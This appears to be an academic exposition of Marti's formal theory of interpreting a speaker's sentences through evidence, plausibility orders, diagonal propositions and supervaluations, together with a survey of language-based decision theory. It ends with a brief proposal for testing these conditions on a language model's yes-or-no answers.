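Marti leaves open how an interpreter finds out what a speaker perceives, except in simple cases such as someone getting wet in the rain. In the thesis, Marti compares the assumption that an interpreter can find this out to Davidson's principle of correspondence.

Knowing what a speaker perceives is easier than knowing everything they believe. When Kurt took the water from the sprinkler for rain, an interpreter using the basic account had to know that he was mistaken. Now the interpreter only needs to know that what Kurt sees is compatible with both rain and a sprinkler. If Kurt considers rain more plausible, that explains his mistake. This fits a definition of evidence that Marti adapts from a 1996 paper by Lewis, in which the evidence set contains every world where the speaker's perceptual experience and memory would be exactly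 as they actually are. The actual world is always in this set, so the evidence is never false or contradictory, and any mistakes come from how the speaker ranks the worlds by plausibility.

The interpreter therefore has to know which circumstances the speaker cannot tell apart. For a speaker with ordinary senses, the interpreter's own senses are a good guide. The interpreter can also check some cases without understanding any words, for example by seeing whether the speaker reaches for an umbrella in one case but not the other. But errors are easy to make and hard to notice. Suppose the speaker at the window can hear rain on the roof and the interpreter, standing elsewhere, cannot. The speaker's evidence is {w}, but the interpreter records it as {w, v} and concludes that the speaker infers rain from drops. The interpreter may still translate p correctly while being wrong about how the speaker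 thinks.

Memory causes a deeper difficulty. The plausibility order is the same in every situation, so by exact covering, a speaker with the same evidence on two occasions must accept the same sentences. Suppose the radio forecasts a wet night on Monday and a dry one on Tuesday. The speaker sees drops on the window both nights but accepts p only on Monday. If the evidence covers only what they can see at the window, it is {w, v} both times and no model fits. Marti, who could think of no plausible behaviour that this account fails to interpret, does not discuss such cases. The same problem arises if a speaker becomes more cautious after drops have misled them a few times.

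Lewis's definition avoids this problem by counting memories as evidence. But the forecast is in a language the interpreter does not understand, so the interpreter cannot record that the speaker has heard a forecast of rain. They could instead include in each world the sounds that came from the radio, and let the plausibility order connect certain sounds with wet weather. This keeps interpretation from presupposing any meanings, but the worlds have to describe everything the speaker remembers hearing and seeing. Since people's memories are always changing, hardly any two situations would have the same evidence, and few evidence sets would exactly cover another, so the covering conditions would rule out very little.

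## When the speaker is unsure what words mean, and sentences about necessity

Someone who hears "sleet" in a weather forecast may not know whether the word covers freezing rain. The models described so far cannot represent this uncertainty, because their worlds differ in the weather but not in what words mean. Marti therefore includes facts about meaning in the worlds and gives each world x its own meaning function Iₓ. Iₓ(p) is the proposition that the sentence p expresses if x is the actual world.

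Suppose "Pui pui" means either that it is raining or that it is not. There are then four worlds:

| World | Weather | What "Pui pui" means there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain | it is raining |
| 2 | rain | it is not raining |
| 3 | dry | it is raining |
| 4 | dry | it is not raining |

World 1 is the actual world. The speaker can see the rain but has no idea which of the two meanings the sentence has, so B = {1, 2}. The acceptance principle does not settle whether they accept "Pui pui", because it mentions *the* proposition the sentence expresses, and there are now two candidates. Marti distinguishes two readings of the principle:

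- On the *disquotational* reading, the speaker accepts a sentence if and only if they believe the proposition it actually expresses.
- On the *metasemantic* reading, the speaker accepts a sentence if and only if they believe that it is true, whatever it expresses.

To compare them, we can list where the sentence is true on each of its meanings:

| Meaning taken from | True at 1? | True at 2? | True at 3? | True at 4? |
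|---|---|---|---|---|
| world 1 | **yes** | yes | no | no |
| world 2 | no | **no** | yes | yes |
| world 3 | yes | yes | **no** | no |
| world 4 | no | no | yes | **yes** |

For the disquotational reading, only the first row matters. The sentence actually expresses {1, 2}, which contains B, so the speaker accepts it. For the metasemantic reading, we judge the sentence at each world by the meaning it has at that same world, which gives the cells in bold. The worlds with a bold "yes" form the *diagonal proposition*,

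D(p) = {x : x ∈ Iₓ(p)},

and the speaker accepts p if and only if B ⊆ D(p). Here D(p) = {1, 4}, which does not contain world 2, so the speaker does not accept "Pui pui". They do not accept its negation either, since D(¬p) = {2, 3}. They believe that it is raining but do not know which sentence to say.

On the disquotational reading, people can accept a sentence that, for all they know, means the opposite of what they believe. This may seem odd, but Marti replies that it seems so because the example is unusual. A speaker's answers depend on what their words actually mean, just as an agent's choices depend on their actual utilities and not on their beliefs about those utilities. People normally know both their utilities and what their words mean. This reply is convincing for words a speaker uses every day, but less so for a word like "sleet" that they know mainly from other people.

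The theorems of the basic account apply on both readings, with I replaced. On the disquotational reading, the actual world's meaning function replaces I, provided this function is the same in every situation. On the metasemantic reading, D replaces I. The speaker's behaviour leaves open what sentences mean at non-actual worlds on the first reading, and everything off the diagonal on the second.

### Pierre, London and the morning star

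Marti traces the disquotational reading to two principles that the philosopher Saul Kripke stated in 1979. The first is that a normal English speaker who isn't being reticent will sincerely assent to "It is raining", on reflection, if and only if they believe that it is raining. The second is that a good translation of a true sentence is also true. Kripke used them to create a puzzle about Pierre, who grows up in France and accepts "Londres est jolie" because of what he has heard about London. Pierre then moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours and accepts "London is not pretty", without realising that this is the city he had heard about. Kripke's principles imply that Pierre believes that London is pretty and also believes that it is not, although he has made no mistake in logic.

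If both names stand for London, no possible world makes both of Pierre's sentences true. On the disquotational reading, his belief set would then be empty and he would accept every sentence, which he does not. The metasemantic reading avoids this because at some worlds "Londres" names a pretty city and "London" names a different, ugly city where Pierre lives. A disquotational interpreter can also make sense of Pierre, but only by deciding that the two names have different meanings for him.

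The metasemantic reading comes from Stalnaker's 1978 paper "Assertion", in which an assertion is a proposal to exclude the worlds where it is false from those the conversation has left open. As Stalnaker explains in *Assertion Revisited*, the difficulty is that some informative statements seem to exclude nothing. An example is "Hesperus is Phosphorus", which uses the old names for the evening star and the morning star and, on Kripke's view of names, is true in every possible world. Let i be the actual world and j a world where the two names belong to different heavenly bodies:

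| Meaning taken from | True at i? | True at j? |
|---|---|---|
| i | **yes** | yes |
| j | no | **no** |

The first row excludes neither world and the second excludes both. The diagonal excludes only j, which is the information the hearer gains.

Stalnaker used the diagonal only to reinterpret utterances that would break a rule of conversation if taken literally. Sider, in *Stalnaker on Assertion*, lists three such rules: the asserted proposition should be true at some but not all of the open worlds, it should have a truth value at each, and the sentence should express the same proposition at each. "Hesperus is Phosphorus" breaks the first and the third. On the metasemantic reading, by contrast, the diagonal always determines acceptance. Marti points out that this makes little difference, because if a sentence has the same meaning at all the open worlds, its diagonal excludes the same open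 worlds as its ordinary meaning.

Stalnaker also considered using the proposition a sentence actually expresses, as on the disquotational reading, but rejected the idea because people in a conversation often do not know which world is actual. Marti considers such ignorance exceptional. That may be true of speakers, but hearers often misjudge what a speaker means. In one of Stalnaker's examples, a policeman tells a driver that the licence requires glasses. The driver answers, "I've got contacts", and the policeman, who thinks the driver means influential acquaintances, says he doesn't care whom the driver knows.

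In 1979, Tyler Burge objected to reinterpreting what people say as claims about their own words, because we don't ordinarily understand people that way. His best-known example is a patient who tells the doctor, "I have arthritis in my thigh", not knowing that arthritis affects only joints. We would normally say that the patient has a false belief about arthritis. On the metasemantic reading, the patient may be right about the thigh and wrong only about what "arthritis" means.

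This is a fair objection to the metasemantic reading as an account of what people believe, but the disquotational reading has trouble with the case too. If "arthritis" has its ordinary meaning and no world has arthritis in a thigh, the patient's sentence is true in no world, and accepting it requires an empty belief set. The interpreter could instead give the word a private meaning for this patient, but Burge rejected that as well. His patient is a problem for any account that represents beliefs only by sets of worlds.

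### Vague words

The two readings also suggest different accounts of vagueness. We needed two copies of the 1.8-metre world to represent the speaker who accepted neither "The man is tall" nor its negation. On the metasemantic reading, the copies differ in that "tall" applies to men of 1.8 metres at one and only to taller men at the other. The speaker knows the man's height but not exactly how tall a man must be for "tall" to apply to him.

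This resembles the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that vague words have sharp boundaries we cannot know. In Williamson's account, the speaker does not know whether the man is tall. Marti needs no fact about tallness beyond the man's height, only an unknown fact about the word "tall".

The explanation does not work on the disquotational reading. The actual world's meaning function would have to make the single sentence "The man is tall" true at one copy and false at the other. Since the copies differ only in what "tall" means, the sentence would be partly about the word "tall", and English speakers do not use the sentence that way.

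For this reading, Marti leaves the worlds as they are and uses several meaning functions at once. Such a set of functions is a *supervaluation*. Bas van Fraassen introduced the method in 1966 for names that refer to nothing, and Hans Kamp and Kit Fine applied it to vagueness in 1975. The speaker accepts φ if and only if

B ⊆ I(φ) for every meaning function I in the set.

In the example, one function assigns "The man is tall" the proposition {w1.8, w2.0} and the other assigns it {w2.0}. If B = {w1.8}, the speaker accepts neither the sentence, which is false at w1.8 on the second function, nor its negation, which is false there on the first. They still accept "The man is tall or the man is not tall", which is true on both functions. A third truth value for borderline cases would have required a non-classical logic.

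Marti proves that when the interpreter knows the speaker's belief sets, supervaluations fit exactly the same behaviour as splitting. Each kind of model can be turned into the other:

1. Given a set of meaning functions, make a copy of every world for each function. Let a simple sentence be true at a copy if that function makes it true at the original.
2. Given a splitting, choose one copy of each world and define a meaning function by what is true at the chosen copies. Repeat this until the choices have included every copy.

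For the tall man, two choices are enough, and they yield exactly the two functions above.

The two methods differ once the interpreter knows only the speaker's evidence and has to infer a plausibility order. Suppose there are two worlds, w and v, and the speaker accepts the following sentences and their logical consequences:

| Evidence | Accepted |
|---|---|
| {w} | ¬q |
| {v} | p and q |
| {w, v} | p |

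Splitting w into two copies can explain this pattern. Suppose p is true at the first copy and false at the second, and v is more plausible than the second copy but not the first. When the evidence allows both w and v, the speaker disregards the second copy and believes p. They remain undecided about q, which is true at v but false at the first copy.

No supervaluation fits this pattern. Since the speaker does not accept p when the evidence is {w}, at least one meaning function makes p false at w. To accept p when both worlds are possible, the speaker would have to disregard w, which would leave only v, so they would also accept q. Marti could not find a realistic speaker who shows this pattern, so it is unclear whether the extra flexibility of splitting is an advantage.

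### A child learning a word

Splitting can also represent a link between beliefs about meaning and beliefs about the weather. Suppose a child indoors doesn't know whether it is raining or which of the two meanings "Pui pui" has, but trusts an adult at the window to speak the truth. The child considers four worlds possible:

| World | Weather | What the adult does | What "Pui pui" must mean |
|---|---|---|---|
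| 1 | rain | accepts "Pui pui" | it is raining |
| 2 | rain | denies "Pui pui" | it is not raining |
| 3 | dry | accepts "Pui pui" | it is not raining |
| 4 | dry | denies "Pui pui" | it is raining |

When the adult says "Pui pui", only worlds 1 and 3 remain. The child still knows neither the weather nor the meaning, but can now work out either one from the other. For example, if they look outside and see rain, they learn what the sentence means.

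Marti describes the child as starting to accept "Pui pui" after finding out that it is raining. But by the definition of metasemantic acceptance, the child accepts the sentence as soon as the adult says it, because it is true at both remaining worlds. People sometimes accept sentences in this way, for example when they trust a physicist who says that quarks have colour. Their acceptance then shows whom they trust, but very little about what they believe about quarks.

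A supervaluation with one function for each possible meaning cannot represent the link. Even after the child sees the rain, one of the two functions still makes "Pui pui" false, so the child would not accept it. The interpreter would have to remove that function as the child learns, and Marti has no theory of how meanings change.

By the theorem, some supervaluation must still fit the child's behaviour. One that does contains a single function, on which "Pui pui" means that the adult accepts "Pui pui", which is the diagonal proposition {1, 3} again. This supervaluation generates the right answers, but it is a poor description of a child who is trying to find out whether the sentence is about rain or dry weather.

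### Why the simplest account of necessity fails

The interpreter may also have a hypothesis about which expression means "necessarily". Let □φ stand for "Necessarily, φ". The natural rule is that □φ is true at a world if and only if φ is true at every world in W. So for any one meaning function, □φ is true at every world or at none.

Combined with the disquotational reading, this has the unwelcome result that a speaker with consistent beliefs who accepts □φ in one situation must accept it in all situations. Because the speaker's beliefs are consistent, their belief set contains at least one world, and □φ is true there under each of their meaning functions. By the rule, □φ is then true at every world under each of those functions, so the speaker accepts it whatever their belief set is.

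Marti's counterexample, adapted from Hilary Putnam, involves a chemist at the time of the discovery that water is H₂O. The chemist holds that water necessarily has whatever composition it actually has. Before the discovery, they thought that water might have some other composition, XYZ, and did not accept "Water is H₂O". After it, they accept "Necessarily, water is H₂O". The chemist is perfectly reasonable, but no model of this kind fits them.

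One response is that "necessarily" covers only some of the worlds a person may consider possible. Marti could not find a concise theorem for this proposal. Another response is that the discovery changed the meaning of "water", so that the word had previously applied to liquids with other compositions. Putnam explicitly rejected this view, and it would also require a theory of how meanings change.

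### Two repairs

The metasemantic reading needs no new machinery. Let h be the actual world, where the liquid in rivers and lakes is H₂O, and let z be a world where it is XYZ. In each, "water" stands for the liquid people there call by that name. "Water is H₂O" therefore has a different meaning at each world:

| Meaning taken from | True at h? | True at z? |
|---|---|---|
| h | **yes** | yes |
| z | no | **no** |

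This example follows the same pattern as Hesperus. To evaluate "Necessarily, water is H₂O", we check whether each row contains only "yes". Only the first does, so the diagonal proposition is {h}. The chemist therefore does not accept the sentence before the discovery, when B = {h, z}, but accepts it afterwards, when B = {h}.

For sentences about necessity, the interpreter has to apply "necessarily" to each row before reading off the diagonal, because the original sentence's diagonal is not enough. If the second row were "no, yes", the original sentence would be true all along the diagonal, and the chemist would accept it whatever they believed. But they would accept the sentence with "necessarily" only after ruling out z, because the second row would contain a "no".

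Marti proves that behaviour fits a model of this kind, with splitting, if and only if it meets the conjunctive covering and consistency conditions of the basic account. Logical consequence now means consequence in S5, the standard logic for necessity when necessity is understood as truth at all worlds. In S5, p follows from □p, and whatever is possible is necessarily possible.

The other repair, which follows the philosopher David Chalmers, keeps the disquotational reading but treats the meaning of a sentence as a set of pairs of worlds. A pair (x, y) belongs to the meaning if someone who took x to be the actual world would judge the sentence true of y. "Necessarily" varies y and keeps x fixed. Whether a speaker accepts a sentence depends on the pairs (x, x), since people form beliefs about which world is actual.

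The table for "Water is H₂O" is the same as before, but Stalnaker and Chalmers interpret it differently. For Stalnaker, each row is a meaning the sentence would have if the facts were different, whereas for Chalmers, the whole table is the single meaning the sentence actually has. A competent speaker can know this meaning without knowing any chemistry, because it specifies how to describe the worlds given each possible discovery.

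Marti combines these two-dimensional meanings with supervaluations to allow for vague words. If the speaker has at most countably many simple sentences, the theorem has the same two conditions. The logic is again S5 if W contains infinitely many worlds. If W contains n worlds, the logic is the stronger S5.n, which adds the principle that if a disjunction of n + 1 sentences is necessary, so is the disjunction of some n of them.

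The extra principle can be too demanding. Suppose W has two worlds and a driver accepts "Necessarily, the light is red or amber or green". The driver must then accept that two of the colours are enough, so that either necessarily the light is red or amber, or necessarily it is red or green, or necessarily it is amber or green, which no sensible driver would accept. If W had only one world, the speaker could not distinguish truth from necessity.

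Splitting avoids this limit because the copies count as additional worlds when evaluating "necessarily". But it also allows something to be contingent merely because words might have had different meanings. In Marti's example, one world has two copies that differ only in what the sentence q means, and p is true at one and false at the other. The speaker accepts neither "Necessarily p" nor "Necessarily not p". For this speaker, p must be a statement about the meaning of q.

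Marti is undecided about whether anyone would plausibly use a sentence like this. If nobody would, the interpreter can require each simple sentence to have the same truth value at all copies of a world, as judged by any one row. Marti conjectures that both repairs would then fit exactly the same behaviour. If someone would use such a sentence, the interpreter should probably have included the facts about q in W from the start. The driver's case also needs a larger W, with a world for each colour.

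### Swapping worlds

Both repairs leave some meanings undetermined even when the interpreter knows all the speaker's beliefs. Take the three worlds w (rain and drops on the window), v (drops only) and u (neither). Let p be "It is raining" and q "There are raindrops on the window". The interpreter can give them their English meanings at every world, or exchange w and u in the row for v:

| Meaning taken from | p in English | q in English | p after the swap | q after the swap |
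|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | {w} | {w, v} | {w} | {w, v} |
| v | {w} | {w, v} | **{u}** | **{v, u}** |
| u | {w} | {w, v} | {w} | {w, v} |

After the swap, if v is the actual world, p means that there are no drops on the window and q means that it is not raining. These are not the English meanings, but we could not detect the difference from any answer the speaker gives. The diagonal is the same, because p is still false and q still true at v itself. "Necessarily" depends only on whether a sentence is true at all the worlds in a row, so exchanging two of them does not affect it.

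Sentences about necessity narrow the possibilities. Without them, the interpreter could fill in everything off the diagonal at will, but now those choices can affect which sentences the speaker accepts. For example, if the interpreter made q true at all three worlds in the row for v, a speaker with B = {v} would accept "Necessarily q".

The swap works because the speaker's beliefs are connected with their sentences only along the diagonal. An interpreter can observe what people say when they believe they are in w or in u, but the data don't indicate which world they have in mind when they believe they are in v and talk about how things might have been. The Bubble Karl example relied on a similar gap, since exchanging two worlds that he could not tell apart changed none of his choices.

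Marti considers two responses. The two tables may not differ in any way that matters, in which case our intuitive idea of sameness of meaning is too fine-grained. Alternatively, the interpreter may need richer data. Preferring tables whose rows are as similar as possible would select English here, but this would be a convention for choosing between models that the speaker's behaviour would not support.

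### Three senses of "meaning"

In the conclusion of the thesis, Marti explains the difference between the two readings by separating three things that people call the meaning of a sentence:

- Its *metaphysical* meaning is whatever the model attaches to a world to represent the facts about what the sentence means there.
- Its *interpretational* meaning is whatever the interpreter needs, besides the belief set, to determine whether the speaker accepts it.
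- Its *compositional* meaning is whatever the rules for "not", "and" and "necessarily" apply to when it is part of a longer sentence.

| | Disquotational reading, with two-dimensional supervaluations | Metasemantic reading |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphysical meaning | the whole set of tables | the row for the world in question |
| Interpretational meaning | the whole set of tables | the rows for all the worlds in the belief set |
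| Compositional meaning | one row of one table | the row for the world in question |

On either reading, the interpretational and compositional meanings differ. Someone who knows all the facts may neither accept nor deny a vague sentence, but under the rules of classical logic it must be true or false at each world. And a chemist can be unsure whether a sentence about water is true, even if it is true at every world under the rule for "necessarily". Lewis had already separated what people believe from what the rules of a language operate on. Schwarz (2017), in *Semantic possibility*, also identifies meanings with sets of worlds, but denies that they are meant to explain how words like "necessarily" combine with sentences, or to capture what an utterance intuitively communicates.

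The readings differ only about metaphysical meaning, which the disquotational reading identifies with interpretational meaning and the metasemantic reading with compositional meaning. So on the disquotational reading, a language such as English is a set of tables that an interpreter can use for all its speakers, while on the metasemantic reading it consists of the beliefs about word meanings that its speakers share.

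Marti leaves the choice open because neither reading clearly gives better interpretations of speakers. The disquotational reading seems more natural for a fluent adult talking about the weather, and the metasemantic reading for the child at the window. An interpreter of both speakers would have to decide when a learner's beliefs about a word become facts about what the learner means by it.

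## Building the possible states out of the agent's own language

Savage's theory takes the states as given and treats options as functions from states to consequences. Marti's interpreter usually chooses the worlds in advance. But people choose between actions such as buying 100 shares of IBM, or buying them only if their broker recommends it. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009) start from options described in this way and derive the states, probabilities and utilities from the agent's preferences. They first presented the work at a conference in 2004 and published a short version in 2006 as "Redoing the Foundations of Decision Theory".

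### Options as programs

An option in this theory is a simple program, such as "if it rains, take the bus; otherwise cycle". It consists of tests, which are yes-or-no questions about the world, and primitive choices, such as taking the bus. The agent can combine tests with "not" and "and", and can put one program inside another, as in "if there is a strike, walk; otherwise, if it rains, take the bus; otherwise cycle". The data are the agent's preferences between programs.

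There are 2ⁿ ways to answer n simple tests, and Blume and colleagues call each one an atom. Atoms play the same role as the complete theories that Marti used as worlds for a single list of accepted sentences. A program assigns one primitive choice to each atom. The program about the strike, for example, assigns walking to both atoms with a strike, the bus to the atom with rain and no strike, and cycling to the atom with neither.

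### The cancellation axiom

The main condition on preferences is the *cancellation axiom*. It concerns two lists of programs, of equal length, that contain the same primitive choices at every atom, each the same number of times. Here are two such lists, with rain as the only test:

| Pair | Program in the first list | Program in the second list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bus if it rains, otherwise cycle | cycle if it rains, otherwise bus |
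| 2 | cycle if it rains, otherwise walk | walk if it rains, otherwise cycle |
| 3 | walk if it rains, otherwise bus | bus if it rains, otherwise walk |

Each column contains the bus, cycling and walking once in rain and once in dry weather. If the agent likes the left-hand program at least as much as the right-hand one in the first two rows, cancellation requires them to like the right-hand program at least as much as the left-hand one in the third. So someone who prefers the left-hand program in all three rows violates the axiom. Nobody who maximises expected utility could have these preferences, because the expected utilities in each column add up to the same total.

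Cancellation implies that preferences are transitive and obey a version of the sure-thing principle, but it is stronger than those two conditions together. Three primitive choices and one test give nine different programs, and Blume and colleagues rank nine such programs in a way that satisfies both conditions but contains exactly the pattern in the table.

### What the theorem constructs

If the agent can compare any two programs, their preferences satisfy cancellation if and only if there are

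- a finite set of states and a finite set of outcomes,
- an interpretation that assigns each test a set of states,
- an interpretation that assigns each program a function from states to outcomes, and
- a probability function on the states and a utility function on the outcomes,

such that the agent likes one program at least as much as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. An agent who cannot compare some programs needs a stronger version of the axiom and a set of probability and utility functions, which must all agree before the agent counts as having a preference.

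When preferences are complete, the construction has four steps:

1. Let the states be the atoms.
2. Find a number for each primitive choice at each atom, such that adding up a program's numbers over all the atoms ranks the programs correctly. Cancellation guarantees that such numbers exist.
3. Let the outcomes be pairs of an atom and a primitive choice, such as "taking the bus in the rain".
4. Choose any probability function that gives every atom a positive probability. The utility of an outcome is its number from step 2 divided by the probability of its atom.

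The word "any" in step 4 matters a great deal, as an example with made-up numbers shows:

| Outcome | Number from step 2 | Utility if P(rain) = 0.5 | Utility if P(rain) = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bus in the rain | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| cycling in the rain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bus in dry weather | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| cycling in dry weather | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |

Every program has the same expected utility in both models. For example, "If it rains, take the bus; otherwise cycle" has an expected utility of 5 in each. We therefore can't infer anything from the agent's preferences about how likely it considers rain. The same problem arose for Savage's theorem, but only once we added a rival explanation, the agent who cares less about money on wet days. Here we don't need to add one, because the outcomes already include the weather.

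Blume and colleagues recognise this, and say that the language of beliefs and desires makes sense for these decisions only if the chosen outcomes have "some justification external to our theory". For cases such as insurance, where the outcomes are sums of money, they prove another theorem with the outcomes fixed in advance. They add lotteries with known odds to the programs, and assume that the agent ranks the outcomes the same way whatever the tests show. An observer can then measure credences much as Savage did with coins.

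### Framing effects

Building the states from the agent's language has a clear advantage when the wording of a choice affects what people choose. In a well-known experiment by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, published in 1982, people chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. One group learned how many patients out of 100 would be alive at each stage, and the other learned how many would be dead:

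| Stage | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| just after treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| after one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| after five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Only 18% of respondents preferred radiation when they read how many patients survived, but 44% did when they read how many died. In Savage's theory, both descriptions refer to the same event, so a person should make the same choice after reading either. In the theory of Blume and colleagues, the descriptions are different tests, and the agent need not treat them as equivalent.

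Let L be the whole description in terms of survivors and D the whole description in terms of deaths. Suppose that step 2 gives surgery the following advantage over radiation at each atom where at least one description is true:

| Atom | Advantage of surgery |
|---|---|
| L and D | 0 |
| L but not D | 1 |
| D but not L | −1 |

An agent who chooses on the condition that L is true adds up the first two rows, gets 1 and prefers surgery. On the condition that D is true, the agent adds up the first and third rows, gets −1 and prefers radiation. These preferences satisfy cancellation, so the agent maximises expected utility, but in one of the states 90 patients live through surgery and it is false that 10 die. A more careful agent assumes that L and D are equivalent. Blume and colleagues represent such background assumptions by a set of tests that the agent treats as axioms, and leave out the atoms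 that contradict these axioms. Only "L and D" then remains of the three rows, so the agent has to make the same choice after either description.

They suggest measuring the strength of a framing effect by the probability of the states where the two descriptions disagree. But unless the outcomes are fixed independently, step 4 allows this probability to be almost anything, so preferences alone cannot measure it.

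"(t₁ and t₂) or t₃" is logically equivalent to "not ((not t₁ and not t₃) or (not t₂ and not t₃))", though few people would notice. To represent agents who miss such equivalences, we can let a state make any of the tests in a finite list true or false, regardless of what "not" and "and" mean. These states are impossible worlds of the kind Halpern and Pucella used for speakers who are not logically omniscient, and the representation theorems still hold when they are included.

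This makes it easy to fit a framing effect after observing it but doesn't help predict one. The theorem would have applied equally well if reading about deaths had made people more willing to have surgery. The people in the experiment also probably didn't consider the extra states possible. Most of them would surely have said yes if asked whether "90 out of 100 live" means that 10 die. By the acceptance principle, they would then believe that L and D are equivalent, even though they chose as if the two were independent. An interpreter who had only their choices would attribute to them a confusion about numbers that their answers would disprove.

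*From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) describes another way to let wording matter. In its section on language-based games, a player's utility depends directly on descriptions, so these games can represent a player who cares about surprise.

### Actions described by their effects

Blume and colleagues use language for the tests but leave primitive choices such as "take the bus" unanalysed. *Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) describes the choices in the same language as the tests. A primitive action has the form do(φ), which means making the sentence φ true. For example, raising the minimum wage to $15 is do(the minimum wage is $15).

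Such a description leaves a lot open, including whether businesses would close after the wage rises. The theory therefore gives each agent a *selection function*, which specifies the state that do(φ) would lead to, for each starting state and each φ. Robert Stalnaker introduced such functions to interpret sentences like "If the wage were $15, businesses would close", which is true if businesses close in the closest state where the wage is $15. Since actions lead from one state to another, the states also serve as outcomes.

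The selection function comes from the agent's preferences. Suppose the agent is indifferent, in the present circumstances, between do(A or B) and do(A), where A and B are complete descriptions of two states. This suggests that the agent expects do(A or B) to bring about A, so the model places A at least as close as B. The theorem requires complete preferences that satisfy cancellation and three further axioms:

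- Making a sentence true when it is already true is no better or worse than doing nothing.
- If φ is equivalent to "φ₁ or φ₂ or … or φₙ", then in any fully described circumstances the agent treats do(φ) as do(φᵢ) for one of these sentences, and does the same with any sentence that lies between φᵢ and φ in strength.
- Closeness is transitive.

Preferences that meet these conditions can be represented by states, a selection function, a probability function and a utility function. The proof also relies on the demanding assumption that the agent has preferences over bringing about every complete description and every disjunction of two of them.

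The test for closeness has a weakness that Bjorndahl and Halpern do not discuss. An agent may be indifferent between do(A or B) and do(A) because they expect do(A or B) to bring about A, or because they don't care whether A or B comes about. In the second case, the proof breaks the tie arbitrarily. So if a minister doesn't care about closures, we can't tell from their preferences whether they expect the higher wage to cause any.

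Framing effects are still possible, but only between simple sentences. The agent might prefer "every citizen earns at least $15 an hour" to "every business pays at least $15 an hour" if these are separate simple sentences in its language. But the second of the three axioms implies that the agent is indifferent between actions whose descriptions are logically equivalent.

### Plans with several steps

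Bjorndahl and Halpern (2023), in *Sequential Language-based Decisions*, extend the theory to plans such as walking to a café and then, if it is open, calling a friend. The test of whether the café is open applies to the state that results from the walk. They prove that any complete and transitive preferences between such plans have a representation if the preferences satisfy a suitable version of cancellation. The three axioms about selection are no longer necessary.

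This is possible because each state now describes both what is true at the start and which states are closest after each possible step, so the agent can be uncertain about how an action would turn out. For example, even in fully described circumstances, an agent might value do(A or B) strictly between do(A) and do(B). This violates the second of the earlier selection axioms, but makes sense for someone who thinks that either could happen. The number of states grows very quickly. With two simple sentences, there are four atoms and 24 ways to order them by closeness. A one-step plan therefore requires 4 · 24 = 96 starting states, and a two-step plan requires 4 · 24⁵, or nearly 32 million.

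The proof gives all these starting states the same probability. In the resulting representation, everyone therefore has a credence of 0.5 in every simple sentence, and people differ only in their utilities. This is legitimate in a proof that some representation exists, but it would be absurd to read the numbers as someone's beliefs. Bjorndahl and Halpern worry instead about cancellation, which they concede is "not particularly intuitive" and hope to break down into simpler axioms.

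Other work adds structure to the language so that more can be inferred from preferences. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) considers actions that set variables to particular values, such as setting an interest rate to 5%. If a central banker is indifferent between setting this rate and setting it while also fixing unemployment at 6%, we can infer, under the theory, that the banker thinks the rate would cause 6% unemployment anyway. Preferences that satisfy certain axioms, including cancellation, yield a causal model, a probability and a utility function, and the paper characterises when the causal model is unique.

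Piermont and Pivato (2024), in *Coarse Descriptions and Cautious Preferences*, drop probabilities altogether. Their agent ranks descriptions, rather as Davidson's speaker ranks sentences, but judges each by the worst thing that could satisfy it. Such an agent prefers "apple" to "banana" if some banana is worse than every apple. Two axioms characterise this behaviour:

- The agent likes a more specific description at least as much as a more general one.
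- If the agent prefers both a and a′ to b, they also prefer "a or a′" to b.

The theorem constructs a set of possible objects and a ranking of them. If the language has a word for "not", there is a unique smallest model of this kind. The drawback is extreme pessimism. A tautology is never better than any other description, because every object satisfies it.

### What the states stand for

In all these theorems the observer understands the tests. When Blume and colleagues write "the noon price of Google stock today is below $600", they know which real circumstances make it true, and the atoms get their content from such sentences. If we replace the sentences with "Pui pui" and "Ling", the proofs still work, but the observer no longer knows whether a given atom is a rainy state or a dry one. Putnam's paradox arises here for the same reason as for a single list of accepted sentences.

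Some states have no description even in the agent's own language. In one example in *Constructive Decision Theory*, the agent prefers $50,000 to 100 shares of Google and the shares to nothing, and its language contains no tests. If the only outcomes are $50,000 and nothing, representing these preferences requires two states, one where the shares are as good as $50,000 and one where they are worthless. Blume and colleagues call these the states where Google is a good investment and a bad one. But the agent has no words for this distinction, and the model would represent the same preferences if the states instead differed in whether the moon was in the seventh house.

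On this approach, different agents need not share any states. One investor may think in terms of price-earnings ratios and another in terms of astrology, but they can still trade as long as both understand "buy 100 shares of Google". This works well for an economist who wants to predict trades, but an interpreter who wants to know what the astrologer believes needs some way to match the astrologer's states with real circumstances.

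*Do You Know What I Mean?* (Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin, 2025) comes closer to this problem by studying translation between two agents' languages. In its example, one agent describes oil prices in steps of $10 and the other in steps of 100 yuan ($15). "Between 500 and 700 yuan" means between $75 and $105, which the first agent cannot say exactly. The first agent's best translations are "between $80 and $100", the most general statement that implies the original, and "between $70 and $110", the most specific statement that the original implies. If only the second agent has considered negative prices, "below 200 yuan" implies no statement the first agent can make, because none of them allows for a price below zero.

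They prove that translations satisfying their axioms exist if and only if both languages can describe events in a single joint set of states. This explains how two people with different states could be talking about the same world, but it does not determine which translation is right. Suppose a speaker's only simple sentence is "Pui pui" and an interpreter's is "It is raining". Translating "Pui pui" as "It is raining" gives a joint set of two states, and so does translating it as "It is not raining".

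Programs offer a way to work out what an agent's words mean, though the theorems don't use it. Someone who chooses "if pui pui, take the bus; otherwise cycle" will later have to carry it out, and an observer can see whether they take the bus in the rain or in dry weather. Like accepting a sentence, taking the bus shows only that the agent believes the test is true, so the observer also has to know what the agent can see of the weather.

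## Testing the conditions on a language model's answers

A language model is in some ways a more convenient subject than Kurt. An experimenter can ask it thousands of questions, start afresh after each one, and control all the information it has besides its training. To test Marti's conditions on such a model, one could translate the theory like this:

| In the theory | In the test |
|---|---|
| sentence | a yes-or-no question |
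| situation | a context, meaning the text before the question |
| evidence set | the worlds where what the context says is true |
| acceptance | a "yes" whose probability is above some threshold |

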